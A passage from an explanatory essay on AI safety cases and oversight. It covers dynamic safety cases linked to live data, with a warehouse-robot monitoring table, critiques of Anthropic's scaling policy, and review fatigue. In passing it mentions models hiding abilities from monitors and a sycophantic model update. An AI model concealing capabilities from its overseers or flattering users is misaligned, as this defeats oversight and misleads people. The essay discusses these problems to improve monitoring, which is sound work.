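METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided some outside evidence on the premise after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy's comparison, however, is with how fast progress would be without AI's help. One of Anthropic's founders acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot of METR's report, which made the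 work harder for others to check.

Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company's chief executive said no incident had prompted the delay. Companies can evidently slow down without an incident, but outsiders cannot rely on voluntary delays.

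### Safety cases linked to live data

An ordinary safety case is a document, and its readers may not notice when the facts it relies on change. In a *dynamic safety case*, developers connect the claims to measurements from the running system. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the idea in 2015, using an example from aviation.

In the robot example, the top claim would be that the robot is acceptably safe around people. That depends on the claim that no child reaches the floor, which in turn depends on the claim that everybody on the floor has a badge. The company links the badge claim to the turnstile, which counts the people who enter and the badges it reads. If it counts 41 people and 40 badges, the software marks the badge claim and the claims that depend on it as doubtful, then alerts the manager who accepted the premise.

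The links show which claims need review and which don't. For example, a missing badge gives no reason to doubt the claim about the battery, so nobody has to review that part of the safety case.

In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the approach to frontier AI models, combining automatic consistency checks with safety performance indicators like those in UL 4600. They demonstrated it on a template for arguing that a model could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. Such an argument has to stay true as the model gains tools and training, so live indicators suit it well. The researchers left open whether the original argument was correct, and if it was flawed from the start, the software will keep reporting that nothing has changed.

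Neither worked example tested whether a dynamic safety case prevents accidents in a system in daily use. The technique also needs something to measure, such as the number of people passing through a turnstile, and no sensor detects when a model has started to hide an ability.

### The warehouse robot's record

The company can now write down why it has not tested the detector on children and what would change its mind.

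| Premise | Observable sign | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody on the floor is an adult with a badge | Turnstile count and badge readings | One more person than badges | Slow all robots to walking pace until staff have found the person; repair the gap within a week |
| Gate staff make no exceptions | A weekly trial in which somebody the guards know asks to come in without a badge | One successful attempt | Put a second guard on the gate; review the premise within a week |
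| Children have no reason to come near | A monthly look at the neighbourhood and the site calendar | A new nursery, a family day or the school holidays | Stop the robots during family events; otherwise review the gate before the change |
| The robot and the site match the record | Software version, speed limit and site plan | Retraining, a higher speed or a new site | Reopen the hazard before the change takes effect |
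| No child is on the floor | Cameras and staff reports | One child | Stop every robot; restart only after a test on children |

Trials of the gate staff have to be frequent. A guard who lets a friend in one time in ten has a 28% chance of passing twelve monthly trials (0.9¹²), but only about a 0.4% chance of passing 52 weekly ones. With weekly trials, the company would probably learn about the guard's habit before the cleaner brought her daughter to work.

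The trials and reviews make skipping the test more expensive than it looked. Suppose they cost $300 a week at each site, and testing the detector on pictures of children would cost $40,000. At one site, the trials and reviews would cost more than the test after about two and a half years. At ten sites, they would do so after about three months, because each site has its own gate and neighbours, while the company could test the detector once for all of them. The company would have to repeat the test after retraining the detector, but could reuse the pictures.

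The comparison somewhat understates the value of the monitoring, since a secure gate also keeps out thieves and adults without safety training. A company that needs the gate anyway may reasonably skip the test. But if it plans to sell the robot to hundreds of warehouses, it should probably take the pictures.

### What can still go wrong

A monitor responds only to the signs somebody chose. If a child climbs in through a loading hatch, the turnstile won't count them. The company can reduce this problem by choosing broad signs, such as any unexpected person on any camera, and by learning from near misses elsewhere. It still can't list every way in, so it also needs a protection that works whether or not the premise holds, such as a bumper that stops the robot when it touches anything. The Therac-20's interlocks were this kind of protection, and they kept patients safe from software faults that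 nobody knew existed.

Developers can also set triggers that suit them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and says the change from version 2.2 broke promises many people had relied on. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of ability. Anthropic replies that a pause by one careful company could leave the developers with the weakest protections to set the pace. Version 3.4 still promises a delay in some circumstances, for example if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

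That reply concerns whether to stop, and it doesn't require the company alone to control when it reassesses. Anthropic could decide for itself whether to pause and still let someone else decide when a new assessment is due. The FDA's advance plans work roughly this way. The EU's Code takes a weaker approach and bars the executive who supports and monitors risk assessment from also running research or product development. Publishing every change to the rules also helps. Critics know about Anthropic's longer interval and revised threshold because the company keeps a public log of such changes.

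Frequent reviews can turn into a formality. If only one review in 50 finds a real problem, a manager who approves everything without reading it will be right 98% of the time. Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval suggests that even conscientious teams do worse work when reviews come too often. One remedy is to schedule fewer reviews and rely more on specific triggers. Another is to test the reviewers, as airports do by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures their screeners see. The warehouse company could occasionally put an outdated site plan in the file and see whether the reviewer objects.

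Finally, updates may come faster than anyone can review them. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* says that evaluators should have at least 20 working days for most methods and risks. A company that updates its model every two weeks would have released two more versions by the time it had the results. It can run quick tests on every version and save the long ones for larger changes, or agree in advance on the range of changes that an existing assessment covers. Both approaches depend on knowing which changes are small, but OpenAI's sycophantic update seemed small to the people who released it. If a developer cannot tell whether the last assessment covers an update, it should hold the update until a new assessment is finished.
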